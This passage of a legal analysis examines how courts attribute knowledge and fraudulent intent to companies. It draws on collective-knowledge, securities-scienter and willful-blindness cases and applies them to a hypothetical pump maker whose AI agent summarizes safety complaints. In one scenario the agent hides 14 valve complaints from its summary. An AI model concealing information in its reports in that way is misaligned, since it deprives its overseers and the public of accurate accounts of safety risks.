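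False alarms are a good reason to resist that argument. If a monitor checks a million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, while real incidents occur once a month, only about one alert in 30,000 is genuine. Such an alert could not support a reasonable belief, no matter who saw it. An alert with a log proving that someone had stolen the model would be strong enough to support one, but a court might still decide that "learning" requires a person.

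EU law gives organizations 72 hours to report a data breach after becoming "aware" of it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an organization is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB adds that organizations must have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. They can report in stages if they do not yet have all the facts. A commentary on JD Supra therefore warns companies that they probably cannot delay the deadline by investigating first.

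Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that the draft did not settle whose awareness inside an organization counts. He wrote that employees at some companies delayed telling senior managers because they wrongly thought this would postpone the notification deadline. A company could try the same thing by leaving alerts with software. An unread alert probably does not make the company "aware", but a regulator could still penalize it for lacking measures to bring the alert to someone's attention.

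The American medical device rules are clearer, because they define awareness by what an employee has learned. The 30-day reporting period does not start when an AI agent processes a complaint. But manufacturers must have procedures for identifying reportable events promptly, so a company that let software read every complaint unchecked could meet the deadline as written and still break the rules.

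### Case A of the pump company

In case A nobody read the complaints, and the agent left them out by mistake. The company still very probably had notice of them. They had reached its complaint system, and a hospital that had bought pumps could argue that a reasonable routine would have brought the complaints to someone's attention.

The company might reply that relying on the agent was a reasonable routine. The success of that argument would depend on how the company had tested and checked the agent. An employee who read ten of the 61 complaints, chosen at random, would have had about a 73 percent chance of seeing at least two about the valve. A company that skipped such a quick check would struggle to show that its routine was reasonable, and a court could well find that it should have investigated the valve or warned its customers.

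It is much harder to show that the company knew its public statement that it "knows of no pattern of faults" was false. The executive who signed the statement had no reason to doubt it. The company had received 14 complaints, but someone would have had to compare them to know that they formed a pattern. Even if a court attributed everything in the agent's output to the company, that would include the agent's mistaken conclusion that there was no new trend.

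A claimant would do better to argue that the company should have checked the complaints before making any statement about them. This argument is about carelessness, so it could succeed without proof that any person or software had recognized the fault.

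## Adding together what different employees knew

In case B of the pump company example, an engineer knew about the valve fault and a support manager knew about the hospital stays. The AI agent's weekly summary was the only link between them, and it did not connect the two facts. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a judge or jury may combine such facts and treat the company as knowing all of them.

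### United States v. Bank of New England

American judges had applied the idea to trucking companies since the 1950s, but the best-known case concerns a bank. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 large cash withdrawals from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time he gave a single teller two to four checks for less than $10,000 each, and the teller handed him the total, always more than $10,000, all at once. Banks had to report cash transactions above that amount within 15 days. The bank reported none of McDonough's withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena, according to Judge Bownes in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

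The bank was guilty only if it had willfully failed to report, meaning it knew of the duty and intended to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury did not need to combine what different tellers had seen, because one teller handled all the checks at each visit.

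Willfulness needed separate proof. Jurors could find it if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told them to assess that indifference by considering how the bank had trained and checked its staff, and whether it had followed its own policies.

The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction had let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communications. Bownes disagreed. He reasoned that large companies divide their operations into small parts, so a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee understood the whole.

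Prosecutors hardly needed the doctrine. One teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and that she once deliberately left one unreported because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookmaker. According to an internal memo, whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on".

In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), lawyers at a firm that defends companies, conclude that the appeals court seemingly relied on Murphy's own intent, which would make the decision an ordinary application of respondeat superior. That reading is a little too simple, since the jury had acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence and could have convicted the bank for its indifference alone. But jurors could not find indifference just by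 adding up what innocent employees knew. They needed evidence that the bank's staff had good reason to ask about McDonough's withdrawals and did not bother. The decision lets prosecutors combine employees' knowledge, but they must prove intent in some other way.

### When knowledge is all a claimant must prove

That safeguard does not apply if the law requires only knowledge. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on standards for reusing radioactive materials and promised that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for companies involved in recycling such materials. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money.

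The trial judge told jurors to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jurors could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and awarded almost $2 million in damages for them, plus $78 for breach of contract. The judge tripled the false-claims damages and added penalties, for a total of about $6.5 million.

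In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Tatel (2010) ordered a new trial on the false claims because of the jury instruction. It allowed jurors to hold SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Tatel called this "negligence or mistake by another name". But he accepted that some employees may have known enough on their own, so a properly instructed jury might still have found SAIC liable.

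He also saw no need for the doctrine under this Act, because Congress had defined knowledge to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a claimant could use the structure as evidence of recklessness, but would still have to persuade the jury that the company had been reckless.

Massachusetts courts take almost the opposite approach. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 2011 decision that allows prosecutors to combine employees' knowledge when an offense requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022, a Massachusetts court relied on employees' combined knowledge to find probable cause for a labor trafficking charge against a company.

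Tatel's approach seems fairer than the Massachusetts rule, though that rule has some logic because it combines facts and not motives. The law treats a knowing wrong as worse than a careless one because somebody was aware of what was happening, and combining what two employees knew does not make either of them aware of it. In a 1988 case against Standard & Poor's, a New York federal court accepted that a company could know what its employees collectively knew, but not that it could have a guilty state of mind that no employee had. Courts similarly disagree about corporate scienter in securities cases.

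### The Pacific Gas and Electric prosecution

On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and injuring 58. Prosecutors charged the company with obstructing the investigation and with 27 knowing and willful violations of pipeline safety rules, many of which involved missing or inaccurate records. They had told the grand jury that it could find willfulness in the actions of PG&E's employees as a whole, without identifying any one employee who was guilty.

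PG&E objected that no court had combined employees' intent in this way. In December 2015 the trial judge let the charges stand. He could dismiss them for a mistake in the grand jury proceedings only if the mistake had prejudiced PG&E, and he did not think the prosecutor had asked grand jurors to "aggregate innocent pieces of information". In his view, grand jurors could consider whether employees who knew about a duty and disregarded it had together shown that the company violated it willfully.

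In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of obstruction and five of the safety violations. The maximum fine was $500,000 per count (Justice Department, 2016), or $3 million in all. Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) treated the verdict as important because prosecutors had not proved that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Steve Solow, who once led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, described the verdict as the first in decades to rest on collective intent (Solow, in *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*).

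The judge's final instruction contradicts that description. According to Nyquist and colleagues, he told the trial jury that it could find PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had acted willfully. Solow writes that jurors could still combine what different employees knew. But the verdict is not a precedent for combining employees' intent.

The important knowledge at PG&E was also widely shared. Egelko reports in *PG&E Kept Faulty Pipeline Database Records, Witness Says* that PG&E engineer Todd Arnett testified it was "commonly known amongst the organization" that the pipeline database was imperfect. The pump company's engineer and support manager had no such shared doubt, because each lacked a fact that the other had.

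### Federal prosecutors' retreat

The Justice Department has since moved away from the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, ruled out "collective knowledge theories" in foreign bribery cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025). That December he and Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also had enough evidence to charge an individual, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions. In the AI memorandum he issued a year later as Attorney General, Blanche was similarly cautious about inferring a mental state from a company's poor controls.

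Nyquist and colleagues doubt that the policy changes much in practice, because courts had already kept the doctrine narrow. They also warn companies not to relax, because a later administration could reverse the policy while old conduct is still open to prosecution, and state prosecutors don't have to follow it. Companies should be especially careful not to appear to exploit divisions between departments, since prosecutors may suspect that the divisions are deliberate.

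### Two narrower versions

Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, would combine employees' knowledge only if senior managers had culpably interfered with the flow of information. *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes* (Gould, 2024) gives Sarch's example of a company that sends a false report to a regulator. Several employees each have information that would together expose the falsehood, but managers have deliberately kept them from sharing it. No employee knows that the report is false, so prosecutors have nobody to convict, and the company benefits.

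This restriction requires a senior person to have done something wrong, which answers the complaint that a company could be convicted merely for being disorganized. It would be harder to fit into English law. Sarch argued that judges could read it into the 2023 senior-manager rule, but section 250, which replaced that rule, still requires a senior manager to commit the offence, and no manager does so in Sarch's example. Horder, who also criticizes the 2023 rule, would instead have widened the separate offence of failing to prevent a crime.

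American prosecutors may not need Sarch's version. Solow argues that an employee who divides up information to avoid liability is willfully blind, and that prosecutors can hold the company responsible for that employee's conduct in the ordinary way.

In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Connor Elliott, a law student at the University of Chicago, focuses on a company's systems instead of its managers' motives. Elliott borrows from management cybernetics, a field that the British academic Stafford Beer founded to study how large organizations regulate themselves. Beer treated each part of an organization as a black box, studying only its inputs and outputs. One part deals with the outside world, and another regulates the first by following day-to-day rules. The regulating part has to discard most of the information it receives, just as a thermostat reduces every temperature to "too hot" or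 "too cold".

Elliott would let a court combine employees' knowledge if a company's regulating system discarded information that the law required it to use. For a specific duty, such as reporting large withdrawals, the court would compare the information the duty requires with what the system could process. For a general crime such as fraud, the court might ask what other firms in the industry do, how often the system had missed the same kind of crime, and how easily the company could have changed the system to catch it.

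Elliott's test protects companies from some bad luck. Suppose a tax preparation firm files a false return because the one employee who knew about the error was out sick. A court that simply added together what employees knew could convict the firm. Under Elliott's test, the firm would avoid conviction if it could show that the failure was inconsistent with its policies and with how staff usually followed them.

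But Elliott's main illustration does not match the facts of the bank case. In his account, McDonough used a different teller for each transaction, and the bank's rules were too crude to catch the pattern. Bownes records that one teller took all the checks, and that the branch manual required staff to count multiple transactions as one. The rules were adequate to catch the pattern, but the staff ignored them.

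The proposal suits an AI summarizer better. The pump company's agent did the job that Beer assigned to the regulating system when it reduced 61 complaints to "no new trend". A court could ask whether the company had designed the agent to preserve the details that safety rules require. But this comes close to asking whether the company was careful, so the proposal is open to Tatel's objection that it punishes negligence under another name. Diamantis's theory of functional knowledge, which also starts from a company's information systems, has a similar problem.

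### Convicting a company when no employee is guilty

Some object that the doctrine is unfair because it may make a company guilty of a crime even when everyone who works there is innocent. PG&E's lawyers accused prosecutors of using the innocent conduct of unnamed employees to "manufacture a corporate criminal". Solow, who quotes them, thinks the doctrine could make companies strictly liable for what their employees know.

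One reply is that companies could exploit a rule that required the same employee to certify a statement and know it was false. In a 2003 case about a government contractor, a federal appeals court refused to combine "innocent" pieces of knowledge held by different employees, but it also refused to require that the employee who certified a false statement be the one who knew it was false. The court warned that such a requirement would lead companies to set up separate offices that only signed certificates. An AI agent makes this arrangement easier, since it can draft a statement for an executive who knows nothing about the subject.

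Elliott argues more broadly that the law punishes companies so that they will prevent crimes, and need not pretend that they have minds like people's. The doctrine also does not seem especially unfair to shareholders, who ultimately pay the fine. They are usually just as innocent when a single employee is guilty, and American law has accepted punishing the company in such cases since 1909.

These are good reasons to hold companies responsible for bad organization, but weaker reasons to convict them of *knowing* something, particularly if they took reasonable steps to find out. People who hear that a company knew its pumps were faulty will assume that somebody there understood the danger and kept quiet.

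In 1997 the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein tried to limit the doctrine by reading the cases as requiring willful blindness. Elliott finds this contradictory, because a company that has all its employees' knowledge already knows the facts it is supposedly avoiding. There is no contradiction if a particular manager was avoiding the facts, but then the court is judging that manager's state of mind and has much less need to combine what different employees knew.

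### Case B with an AI agent in the middle

If a safety officer had written the pump company's weekly summary, the officer would have learned both facts, and an American court would not have needed a special doctrine. Bownes was concerned about companies that divide knowledge among their staff, and a company can divide it more thoroughly by using software to pass information between departments.

If a court combines the engineer's knowledge with the support manager's, the company knows that the valves were faulty and that some patients had been in hospital. It does not automatically know that the valves were responsible, because neither employee had reached that conclusion. In a 1974 trucking case that Bownes quoted, the judge rejected the excuse that no single person had all the information and "would have comprehended its full import". A prosecutor could use that phrase to argue that the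 company's combined knowledge includes whatever one person would have concluded from both facts. But the court would then be guessing what an imaginary employee would have thought, much as Lord Mance proposed for the cryptocurrency trades in *Quoine*.

| Approach | Likely result in case B |
|---|---|
| Bownes, for a willful offence | The company knew both facts, but a prosecutor must also prove an employee's intent or the company's flagrant indifference |
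| Tatel, for a false claim | The court does not combine the facts, so a claimant must show that the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant |
| Massachusetts, for an offence requiring only knowledge | The company knew both facts and could be guilty if they are enough |
| Sarch | The court does not combine the facts, because no senior manager interfered with the information |
| Elliott | The court combines the facts if the agent was unable to preserve information that the law required the company to use |

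The company is probably at greater legal risk for failing to report the fault than for its public statement. Nyquist and colleagues point out that the older trucking cases behind the PG&E ruling all involved a specific legal duty to act. The judges in those cases also accepted plain indifference to that duty as willfulness. A medical device maker has such duties, but the device reporting rules refer to what an employee has learned, which may not cover two employees who each knew half the facts.

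Fraud is much harder to prove. The executive who signed the statement that the company "knows of no pattern" did not intend to deceive anyone, and the engineer and support manager played no part in making it. Adding together what those two knew does not give any of the three a dishonest purpose.

### Whether stored information counts

In case A, a court has no employees' knowledge to add together, because nobody read the complaints. The instruction in the bank case covered only what employees knew within the scope of their work, so a fact stored only in software adds nothing to the total unless an employee reads it.

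The Supreme Court took a similar view of paper files in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement that contradicted stories in its own files. The Court held that the "mere presence of the stories in the files" did not prove that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The people responsible for publishing it had to have the required state of mind. Solow treats this as a rejection of collective knowledge, but the Court was discussing unread files, not facts that different employees knew. It also applied an unusually demanding standard to protect free speech. The case is better authority against treating everything in an organization's database as something the organization knows.

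A prosecutor might still use Bownes's reasoning to argue that if a company can't escape liability by dividing knowledge between two clerks, it shouldn't escape by replacing one of them with software. But a database also contains mistakes. The pump company's system held 14 reports of a valve fault, the agent's conclusion that there was no new trend, and perhaps old test results showing that the valves worked. Someone who read all of this could decide what to believe, but a court that merely added it up would find that the company knew both that the valves were faulty and that they were fine.

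If courts counted everything in storage as knowledge, almost every large company would be held to know almost everything in its files, including attachments nobody had opened. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep fewer records, the opposite of what Blanche's memorandum encourages. A court could avoid this by using stored complaints as evidence that the company was careless or indifferent, without treating them as things it knew.

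AI search tools matter for the same reason. Under Bownes's approach, a company's size never excused a lack of knowledge, but it can help explain why the company was not reckless or indifferent. Fast search weakens that explanation, as Perrier argues about boards. The 61 complaints can be paired in 1,830 ways, and grouping them by the part that failed is an obvious check for any medical device maker.

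A company's million documents form about 500 billion possible pairs. Software can find many connections without comparing every pair, but somebody still has to decide which connections matter and read the results. After an accident, an investigator knows which two documents to look for, and it is easy to forget that nobody at the company knew this beforehand. A claimant would have a much stronger case if an employee had already asked about the valves, or if the company routinely used such software to study its sales but had never run it on its complaints.

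## Fraud claims over company statements drafted by AI

The pump company told the public that it "knows of no pattern of faults". Suppose its shares trade on an American stock exchange and the price falls sharply when news of the valve fault gets out. Investors who bought shares between the statement and the news could sue for fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which implements it. Their claim would concern a statement that an AI system wrote. *Regulating AI Washing* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) discusses a different kind of suit, over exaggerated claims about AI products.

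### What an investor must plead

Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. An investor must prove a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with buying or selling a security, reliance, a financial loss, and that the misstatement caused the loss. Courts usually presume reliance for widely traded shares, because a false statement affects the price everyone pays.

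Scienter here means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Appeals courts also accept recklessness, but only if the speaker departed drastically from ordinary care and the danger of misleading investors was either known to the speaker or too obvious to miss.

Since 1995, investors have had to plead specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court explained in *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007) that the inference must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, so a tie favors the investor.

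The investor has to meet this standard before discovery, when each side must hand over its documents. So the investor would normally get the agent's logs, its instructions and the 61 complaints too late for them to help. Investors' lawyers often rely on former employees instead, but former employees can't describe complaints that only software read.

*Structural Scienter* (Erickson, 2024) cites a database of 6,550 securities class actions filed since 1996, of which 5,980 had ended in dismissal or settlement and only nine had gone to a verdict. For most companies, then, the judge's ruling on the complaint is the most important one.

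Investors usually sue the company along with its officers. A court has to consider the company's state of mind separately, because a company can publish documents that no officer signed, and an officer may know the truth without speaking publicly. In a 2005 case against the tire maker Bridgestone, the Sixth Circuit dismissed the claim against a chief executive because the investors had not connected him with the false statements, but it let the claim against the company continue because of what he knew.

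### Whose state of mind counts

The Fifth Circuit took the strictest of the main approaches in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004). INSpire's chief executive had said that new software contracts would bring in more than $30 million in their first year, although the software could not handle the work. The court considered only what was known or intended by the officials who made or issued a statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. It refused to consider the collective knowledge of all the company's employees. So if one officer makes a false statement in good faith, and another knows the truth but had no part in the statement, the company has not committed fraud.

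INSpire's investors could still meet this test. According to *Speech Without Speakers* (Ligansky, 2024), the chief executive had helped negotiate the contracts and, a few days after praising them, made more than $2 million by selling shares.

Judge Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated*, made it easier for investors to bring fraud claims after the Supreme Court sent the *Tellabs* case back to the Seventh Circuit. Tellabs made equipment for fiber optic networks, and more than half of its sales came from one switching system, the TITAN 5500. In early 2001 it told investors that the 5500 was "still going strong" and that demand for the new 6500 was "very strong". The complaint alleged that Tellabs's largest customer had just halved its orders for the 5500, that Tellabs was sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of systems they had not requested,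 and that it shipped no 6500s during the entire period.

Posner considered whether this could have been an honest mistake. He imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates the company's earnings and passes the figure up to senior managers, who publish it in good faith. The company would have no scienter, even if the managers were careless not to catch the error. He contrasted this with General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors might not know who had lied, but the people who approved the announcement would have known enough about the business to see that it was false. Posner thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that Tellabs's senior managers had been misinformed about their two most important products, and he let the case go ahead.

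The Second Circuit's *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008) adopted Posner's reasoning five months later. A pension fund had bought about $450,000 of bonds backed by loans for manufactured homes. It accused Dynex and a subsidiary of hiding how carelessly they had made the loans. The court agreed that a complaint need not identify a guilty individual, although the fund would have to prove at trial that one existed. But the fund had pointed only to raw data on missed payments, not to any report that compiled it. Managers might have made careless mistakes because of false information from subordinates. The court ordered the complaint dismissed but allowed the fund to file a better one.

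An AI summarizer would make that defence easier. The pump company's complaints were raw data too, because the agent never turned them into a report of a valve fault. The "no new trend" summary was false information from below, and the executive could produce a copy of it.

The Sixth Circuit's *Ansfield et al. v. Omnicare et al* (2014) looked for a middle course. The court worried that under the *Southland* approach, a company could keep itself ignorant by closing off communication between departments. But if every employee's knowledge counted, a company might be liable for what it said about a product because a junior employee in another country knew better. So the court listed the people whose states of mind are relevant:

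- the person who issued the statement
- anyone who authorized, requested, reviewed or approved it, supplied information for it, or helped to write it, including by suggesting what to leave out
- any director or senior manager who, after its release, ratified it, tolerated it or recklessly disregarded it

The main difference from *Southland* is that a senior manager who played no part in making a false statement can make the company liable by tolerating it afterward. Omnicare's investors still lost. The company's head of internal audit had found false reimbursement claims at all 18 facilities he examined, while the company kept saying it believed its billing followed the rules. The court thought his state of mind might count, but found the innocent explanations stronger.

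Two years later the same court decided *Doshi v. General Cable*, summarized in the law firm Lane Powell's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal on Scienter Grounds in Doshi v Genl Cable* (2016). An executive knew about theft and accounting errors in Brazil. The court attributed his knowledge to the company but not his scienter, because the investors had not alleged that he drafted, reviewed or approved the company's false statements. A company can therefore know a fact that contradicts its public statement without committing fraud.

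Decisions since 2020 have not settled the disagreement. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), investors complained that a medical supplier had advertised its surgical gown as giving the highest protection against infection when the gown had failed many quality tests. They could not identify anyone with scienter, so they argued that the gown was too important for senior officers not to have known about the failures. The Second Circuit rejected the claim and said it would infer scienter from a statement alone only in "exceedingly rare instances".

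The Tenth Circuit in 2020 and the Third Circuit in 2021 declined to choose a rule. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit questioned whether "collective scienter", the securities version of the collective knowledge doctrine, is viable. The same year, a federal judge in Illinois considered an argument that many people at Boeing knew of a problem, but found that senior managers would not necessarily have known. Erickson sees most courts moving toward emphasizing senior managers, as in *Omnicare*, though they describe their rules differently. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the question by 2024.

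### Who makes a statement that AI drafted

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person or organization with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. An investment adviser had helped write prospectuses for mutual funds, but the funds were legally separate and had issued the prospectuses themselves. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who does not control what the speaker finally says.

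Under this test, an AI system that drafts a statement is like a speechwriter, so neither the system nor the model's developer makes the statement. The pump company made its statement by issuing it in its own name. The executive who signed it very likely made it too, and under *Southland* a signature is enough to connect an officer with a document. But a name on a document can be a formality, as Michael McDonald's was on the letters cancelling the humanities grants. Ultimate authority might then belong to whoever told the agent what to write.

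Despite *Janus*, people can sometimes be liable for fraud over statements they didn't make. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court held that a banker who knowingly emailed false statements to investors could be liable for taking part in a fraud, even though his boss had supplied the content. An employee who sent out an AI draft knowing it was false would be in much the same position.

Companies also use AI agents to answer investors' questions, and those answers may carry no one's signature. In *Agentic AI, corporate communication, and market integrity*, a policy letter from the Leibniz Institute SAFE in Frankfurt, Bauer and Langenbucher (2026) argue that whatever an AI system tells investors through a channel the company controls should count as the company's own communication. They consider the existing rules on disclosure and market abuse broadly adequate, but they want companies to keep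 auditable records of what the AI produces, separate public from confidential data, and have people oversee any message that could affect the market.

This proposal would treat the statement as the company's, which seems right, since the company chose to let the agent speak for it. It would not establish scienter, because in an American fraud case the investor would still need to identify a person who knew the answer was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

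The blog post *Can AI Act With Scienter?* considers whether the AI system itself might have the required state of mind, then suggests that the issue may instead be whether using AI to draft disclosures is reckless. The second approach is far more promising, because *Southland* refers to officials and Posner objected to giving a company "a state of mind that none of its employees had".

Drafting with AI is hardly an extreme departure from ordinary care now that it is spreading, though ignoring known errors might be. The post cites no case about an AI-drafted disclosure, and none of the decisions described here involved one, so predictions have to rest on cases about human authors.

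### When a statement is too false to be a mistake

Ligansky argues that courts should make more use of Posner's SUV example. Courts that follow it generally require the false statement to concern a core operation, which often means the company's main product. Ligansky imagines a drug company that calls its new brain cancer treatment "100% safe and effective", although scientists at a foreign subsidiary have found a side effect that will prevent its approval. Investors who sued would probably lose, because the drug has no sales yet and so is not a core product.

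Ligansky would let them proceed. Senior managers tend to follow an important launch closely, so they very likely knew the truth. Ligansky would allow the same inference whenever a company makes a dramatically false statement about something that substantially affects its value. This is a sensible reading of the 1995 law, which requires a strong inference of scienter but does not require the investor to name anyone.

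Ligansky acknowledges the objection that a case may then go ahead even though nobody lied. The company could disprove the inference later, but few companies risk a trial. Discussing collective scienter, Erickson similarly argues that a pleading rule that lets too many cases through can do as much harm as a trial rule that does, because nearly all cases end early.

AI drafting strengthens the objection, because a language model can produce a dramatically false figure without anyone intending it. Suppose executives at a large group of companies publish ten dramatically false statements a year knowingly and another five by mistake. An investor who can show only that a statement was dramatically false has two-to-one odds in favor of scienter, enough to satisfy the Supreme Court's test. If AI drafting adds ten more mistakes that nobody catches, the odds fall to two to three, and the same evidence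 is no longer enough.

These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a court should also ask who read the draft. An executive at General Motors who read the SUV announcement would notice the error whether a clerk or a chatbot had made it. Without evidence that a knowledgeable person read the announcement, a court can infer much less about anyone's intent from the size of the error.

### The pump company's statement

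Since the pump company's statement may have been literally true, its investors would do better to argue that it was misleading. Readers would probably assume that someone had looked at the complaints first. In 2015, in another case against Omnicare, the Supreme Court accepted that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits facts about how little the speaker did to check it. That case arose under a securities law that, unlike Rule 10b-5, did not require scienter.

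| Approach | Who must have known of the pattern, or recklessly ignored it | What the investor must plead |
|---|---|---|
| *Southland* | The executive who signed, or an official who ordered or approved the statement or supplied information or wording for it | Facts about that person's state of mind |
| *Tellabs* and *Dynex* | Someone whose intent counts as the company's | Facts about that person, or a falsehood so dramatic that somebody senior must have known |
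| *Omnicare* | Anyone who helped prepare or approve the statement, or a senior manager or director who let it stand | Facts about that person's state of mind |
| Ligansky's proposal | Someone who made or approved the statement | As in *Tellabs*, but the falsehood need not concern a core product |

In case A, where no person read the complaints, the investors would very probably lose under every approach. The AI agent played the role of Posner's clerk, and the executive was at worst careless. Fourteen complaints are also far less glaring than a million missing SUVs. If the investors in *Jackson* could not rely on numerous failed tests of a surgical gown, these investors could hardly rely on complaints that nobody had compared.

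The summary would even help the company, because courts treat a conflict between internal reports and public statements as a sign of fraud, and here the two agreed.

If the agent had used their reports, the engineer and the support manager in case B might count as having supplied information for the statement. But their reports were true, and neither of them knew both facts. *Omnicare* would help the investors only if a senior manager had learned both facts and let the statement stand.

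The investors would have their best chance in case C. The executive who told the agent to leave out unconfirmed complaints shaped the information behind the public statement, so the executive's state of mind would probably count under any of these approaches, even if a colleague signed the statement. *Omnicare* covers people who suggest leaving wording out of a statement, which is close to what this executive did. The investors would still need specific facts suggesting that the executive suspected a fault. Without a source inside the company, they might not learn of the instruction in time to plead it.

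In case D, the outcome could depend on whether an employee or an AI agent hid the 14 complaints. Posner discussed a subordinate who knowingly gives superiors false information to help the company. He read *Southland* as implying that the company would be liable, though he did not need to decide the point. If a safety officer had hidden the complaints so that the company would meet a target, its investors could have argued that the company was liable on this basis. Because an AI agent hid them, the investors would need to show scienter in one of the people responsible for the agent or the statement.

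## When not knowing was the company's own choice

No court can question an AI agent about why it left 14 valve complaints out of a summary, but people decided what the agent would read, what it should leave out and whether anyone would check its work. If nobody at the pump company knew about the fault because somebody arranged not to find out, a court may treat the company much as if it had known.

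The agent's instructions are the natural place to start, and their date can matter more than their wording. "Leave out unconfirmed complaints" looks routine if an executive wrote it when the company first installed the agent, but far worse if the executive added it the afternoon after an engineer warned about the valves.

### The copied deep fryer

The usual American test for willful blindness comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. SEB had invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. A competitor, Pentalpha, copied all but the fryer's cosmetic features to make one for the American company Sunbeam. It worked from a model sold overseas, and its chief executive, John Sham, knew that such models usually carry no US patent markings. Sham then asked a lawyer whether Pentalpha could sell its fryer, but didn't tell the lawyer it was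 a copy.

Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent. The Court held that willful blindness could take the place of knowledge if two conditions were met:

- the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed
- the defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it

A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as the test. The Supreme Court rejected it because a known risk may be much less than a high probability, and because indifference requires no active effort. Pentalpha still lost. The Court could think of no reason for Sham to withhold information from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

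Case C of the pump company example is similar. Sham withheld the most important fact from a lawyer and got a reassuring opinion, and the pump executive kept the unconfirmed complaints out of the summary and got a finding of "no new trend". But Sham certainly knew what he was withholding, while the executive may not have known what the complaints described.

It is less clear whether deciding not to look counts as a deliberate action. The main text of the Court's opinion suggests it doesn't. But a footnote supporting the test cites an appeals court that found ignorance deliberate when a defendant had strong warning signs and "intentionally failed to investigate". A claimant would be safer with evidence of an active step to avoid knowing, such as cancelling a planned audit.

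Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that "willful blindness is not knowledge", since someone can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that willfully blind people are always as culpable as those who know, and suggested that their reasons for staying blind might matter. His point about reasons is fair for an executive who had a sound business reason for the filter.

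### What SuperValu actually believed

Judge Tatel noted in the SAIC case that knowledge under the False Claims Act includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court settled in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) that all three depend on what the defendant thought, not on what a reasonable person might have thought.

The pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway had to tell federal health programs their "usual and customary" prices. Whistleblowers accused them of reporting full retail prices while selling mostly at a discount. According to the whistleblowers' evidence, Safeway charged $10 for a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug in 94 percent of cash sales, but reported prices as high as $108. The court's full opinion appears in the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), filed in a case against the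 insurer Cigna.

The chains replied that someone could reasonably read "usual and customary" to mean retail prices. An appeals court had accepted this defense, whether or not the chains themselves had believed that reading. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent the cases back. Both chains had received a notice in 2006 explaining that the phrase referred to discounted prices, and SuperValu executives had described their discount program in emails as a "stealthy approach". If the executives understood the notice, it would not matter that someone else might have honestly misread the phrase.

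| Mental state | What the defendant believed | What the defendant did |
|---|---|---|
| Willful blindness (*Global-Tech*) | The fact was highly probable | Took deliberate steps to avoid learning it |
| Deliberate ignorance (False Claims Act) | There was a substantial risk that the statement was false | Intentionally avoided checking |
| Reckless disregard (False Claims Act) | There was a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim was false | Submitted the claim anyway |

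Suppose the pump company sells to veterans' hospitals and certifies on each invoice that it has investigated every serious complaint. An executive who signs while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the certification is false has acted recklessly, even if the executive did nothing to stay ignorant.

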